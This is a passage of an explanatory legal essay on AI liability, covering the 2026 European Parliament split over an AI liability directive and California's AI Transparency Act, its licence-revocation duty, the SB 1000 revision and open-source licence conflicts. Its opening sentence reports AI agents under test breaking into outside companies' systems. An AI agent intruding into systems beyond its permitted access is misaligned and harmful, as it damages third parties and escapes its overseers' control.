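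The debate over AI liability resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into outside companies' systems. In September, heise online's *Schäden durch KI* (2026) noted that the EU was reportedly discussing the issue again and that critics had called the earlier proposal premature. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the question in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger and wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

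On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, argued that the Act already gives Europe a complete set of rules. Her point has some force for the most advanced models, because the Commission can now investigate them and fine their developers. But the fines don't go to the people harmed, and the Act doesn't give them a way to claim compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a phone charger when it injures someone. People in Europe who lose money or suffer discrimination still lack help, and a liability law aimed mainly at hacking by AI agents might not provide it.

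The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament, has joined Socialists and Greens in pointing to gaps in the law. Members can ask for a new directive, but only the Commission can formally propose one. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, insisted at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

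## California's AI Transparency Act: a duty to police licensees

Publishers that forbid harmful uses can usually ignore a breach. BigScience has no duty to pursue someone who harasses a colleague with BLOOM, and Meta can decide for itself whether to terminate a Llama licence. California's *AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) removed that choice for some publishers of image, video and audio generators. It required them to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the hidden labels on AI-generated content. The state replaced this rule less than two months after it took effect, following an argument about whether anyone can revoke an open-source licence.

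### What the 2024 law required

SB 942 covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These publishers had to provide a free tool for detecting content from their own system and offer users a visible label. They also had to put a latent disclosure, a hidden marker that software can read, into the images, video and audio their systems created. The marker had to include the publisher's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Text didn't need a marker, so the clinic's triage tool wouldn't have needed one.

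The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for legislators, describes the harms that prompted the law. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 pupils circulated at a California middle school. In Hong Kong, a company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. The committee noted that people had exploited open-source models to make fake nudes cheaper and easier to produce.

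SB 942 made publishers use their licences to stop adopters from switching off the hidden marker. A publisher had to require by contract that each licensee keep the system able to add the marker. If the publisher knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

The contract requirement resembles OpenRAIL's flow-down clause, except that a statute imposed it and publishers also had to enforce it by a deadline.

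Oddly, a publisher risked a larger penalty than the licensee that had removed the labels. A publisher that broke the law owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted separately, so one that failed to act on what it knew for 30 days after the deadline could owe $150,000. A licensee that kept using the model after losing its licence faced only a court order to stop and the government's legal costs.

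The duty to revoke a license depended on what the publisher knew. It did not require the kind of control that mattered in the *Tulip Trading* appeal, so it applied even to downloaded copies.

AB 853, an amending bill titled *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2025), postponed the start of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

### The dispute over SB 1000

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the 2024 law, proposed SB 1000 to update it before it took effect. The bill removed the million-user threshold, so a student who posted an image generator online would have the same duties as a large company. It still required publishers to bind licensees, now through the terms of the licence. After amendments in June, a publisher would have 72 hours, up from 48 in an earlier draft, to terminate the licence of an "identifiable" licensee who broke the rules, and would have no duty to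 monitor anyone.

The Senate had passed the bill by 33 votes to 1, and the committee's analysis of 16 June listed no opposition. A week later GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. GitHub argued that developers can safely build on each other's work because open-source licences are "perpetual and irrevocable", and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty for everyone further down the supply chain.

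The coalition also thought revocation was unnecessary because the law already covers developers who modify AI systems and offer them to the public. It preferred the approach in the European Union's code of practice on AI transparency. According to GitHub, that code allows open-source publishers to simply tell downstream users about best practices in their documentation.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, the non-profit that sued Vizio over the GPL, took the other side. In July, Kühn (2026) argued in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that the conflict was imaginary, because the AI systems in wide use aren't open source and GitHub hadn't named any model that the law would block. Kühn added that permissive licences let a publisher add its own terms, and that the GPL already deals with laws that conflict with it. Kühn also suspected that the companies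 simply disliked having to do more for their users.

The Software Freedom Conservancy offered supporters a template letter to senators, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, which makes the same points more briefly. In August, WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and verify video evidence, told Becker that it found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive. WITNESS wanted to keep mandatory termination, which it called the only way to stop a licensee who had stripped out the disclosures.

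### What the licences allow

The Apache licence supports the coalition's position. Its copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and the licence ends only the patent permission, for people who bring patent lawsuits. Removing a label is an ordinary modification, which the licence allows. The MIT licence doesn't use the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable", but Kühn accepts that it is irrevocable too.

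Kühn is right that a publisher can add terms to a permissive licence. A company that owns a model could release it under the MIT text plus a clause requiring users to keep the labels. But the combined licence would no longer be open source, because it would restrict how people may modify the model. The added clause also wouldn't apply to copies already downloaded under the plain MIT text. Publishers could therefore have obeyed the bill, but only by giving up open-source licensing for these systems.

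Version 3 of the GPL makes its permissions irrevocable as long as users meet its conditions, and users who break those conditions automatically lose the permissions. Kühn sees this as the kind of termination California wanted. But the GPL lets people change the software however they like, so someone who deletes the labelling code hasn't broken its conditions.

Kühn mainly relies on section 12 of version 3, which covers people whose other legal obligations contradict the licence. Someone who can't satisfy both "may not convey it at all", meaning that they must stop passing on copies. This accounts for a law like California's, but by ending distribution, which is close to what the coalition feared. The section also wouldn't affect someone who strips the labels but doesn't pass the copy on.

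If a court disagreed with this analysis, Kühn suggests expanding section 7's list of extra restrictions that people may attach to GPL software. That would require a new version of the GPL, since recipients may delete any restriction that isn't on the current list.

A critic replying to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) objected that a publisher who revoked an open licence under the 2024 law would be in breach of that licence, because the user had done only what it allowed. This seems slightly overstated, since courts rarely punish people for obeying a statute, but a user could argue that the revocation had no effect. The critic also objected that SB 1000 would force publishers to add terms that no open-source licence may contain, which was correct for the June draft.

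Kühn's point that the systems aren't open source applies well to a service like ChatGPT, whose users never receive the model. It is weaker for downloadable image generators, since Black Forest Labs has released at least one under the Apache licence. Many people wouldn't call such a model open source without its training data, but the licence is still irrevocable.

The coalition probably exaggerated the disruption. Under the June amendments, a publisher had to act only when it knew that an identifiable person had removed the disclosures, and it would seldom know this when downloads were anonymous.

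### The law since 30 September 2026

SB 1000 became law on 30 September and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it replaces revocation with notice, remediation and reporting for licensees. The bill text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026) still allows a publisher to terminate a licence but no longer requires it to.

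| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers covered | More than a million monthly users | Any number of users |
| When licensing the system | Require by contract that the licensee keep the labels | Notify the licensee of its duties under the law |
| On learning that a licensee has removed them | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licence or send a warning within 72 hours |
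| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the licence is revoked | After a warning, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report which within 96 hours |
| If the licensee refuses | Court order and legal costs | Publisher reports it to the Attorney General, and it may owe $5,000 |

Publishers still owe $5,000 for each day of a violation. The daily rule applies to a licensee only if it also offers a system to the public, which makes it a publisher under the law. A publisher that falsely presents its system as assistive technology for disabled people to claim a temporary exemption owes $50,000 a day.

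The new version also ends pending lawsuits over conduct that is now legal. If a publisher had warned a licensee in September instead of revoking its licence, a lawsuit against the publisher over that decision could not continue.

The coalition won the main argument. A publisher can release an image generator under the unmodified Apache licence and put the required notice beside the download. The licensee's duty to repair the system or stop using it comes from the statute, like any other law that users of open-source software must obey. But California didn't adopt the European approach as the coalition described it. Beyond writing good documentation, a publisher that discovers a violation must act within three days and may have to report one of its own users to the state.

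A small publisher, such as the student with an image generator, can meet the requirement for a detection tool, now called a disclosure verification tool, by linking to someone else's. The student must still add a hidden marker that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, "to the extent it is technically feasible". This may never be feasible with downloadable software, because users can edit the code. The sensible reading is that the student has to do what is possible, because the law also has rules for licensees who manage to strip out disclosures.

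As with known defects, a publisher that never reads its users' messages has less to do than one that does.

### One copy without its label

Suppose a company in San Jose releases a free image generator under the Apache licence, with code that adds a hidden label to every picture. A landlord in Fresno downloads it, deletes that code, and makes pictures of a smashed bathroom to justify keeping a tenant's $2,000 deposit.

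The tenant uploads the pictures to the company's verification tool, which finds nothing. This doesn't show that the pictures are real, but a small claims judge might think it does. The company doesn't know what the landlord did, so it has no duty to act, and the law doesn't require it to investigate.

Suppose the landlord explains his trick under his own name on the company's user forum, and an employee reads the post at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to terminate his licence or warn him.

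If the company terminates the licence, the licensee can answer that the Apache permission is irrevocable. As Slater puts it, with open-source software "permission persists for all those who downloaded it". The company could sue him for copyright infringement, but it would have to show that the termination took effect and that copyright protects the part of the model he is using, which is doubtful for the weights. It can't delete the file from his computer. Anyone he has given a copy to also holds permission directly from the company.

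A warning may be more effective. Under the enacted text, the duty to repair the system or stop using it falls on a licensee who "receives a notice", so a termination without a warning may not trigger it. Once warned, the landlord has 96 hours to comply and report back. If he doesn't reply or admits that he hasn't complied, the company must report him to the Attorney General, who can sue him for the $5,000. But if he falsely replies that he has stopped, the law doesn't require the company to check his claim or report him.

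Termination would work much better against a business that sells a photo app and runs the model on the San Jose company's servers, because the company could close the business's account within minutes. A business that ran its own copy would still be identifiable, with customers and money to lose, and would itself owe $5,000 a day for offering the stripped system to the public. From January 2027, websites that host models must not knowingly offer ones that don't add the disclosures, so Hugging Face would have to take down a stripped version once it knew the disclosures were missing.

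Labels also disappear by accident. WITNESS explains that Content Credentials, the most widely used system for recording where a file came from, are tied to the file's exact contents, so cropping a picture breaks the link. WITNESS asked legislators to require a new disclosure linked to the original after such edits, but the enacted law doesn't include that requirement.

None of this gets the tenant her $2,000 back. Only the Attorney General and local government lawyers can sue for penalties under the law. She can still sue the landlord for the deposit, but the company's compliance won't help her prove that the pictures are fake.
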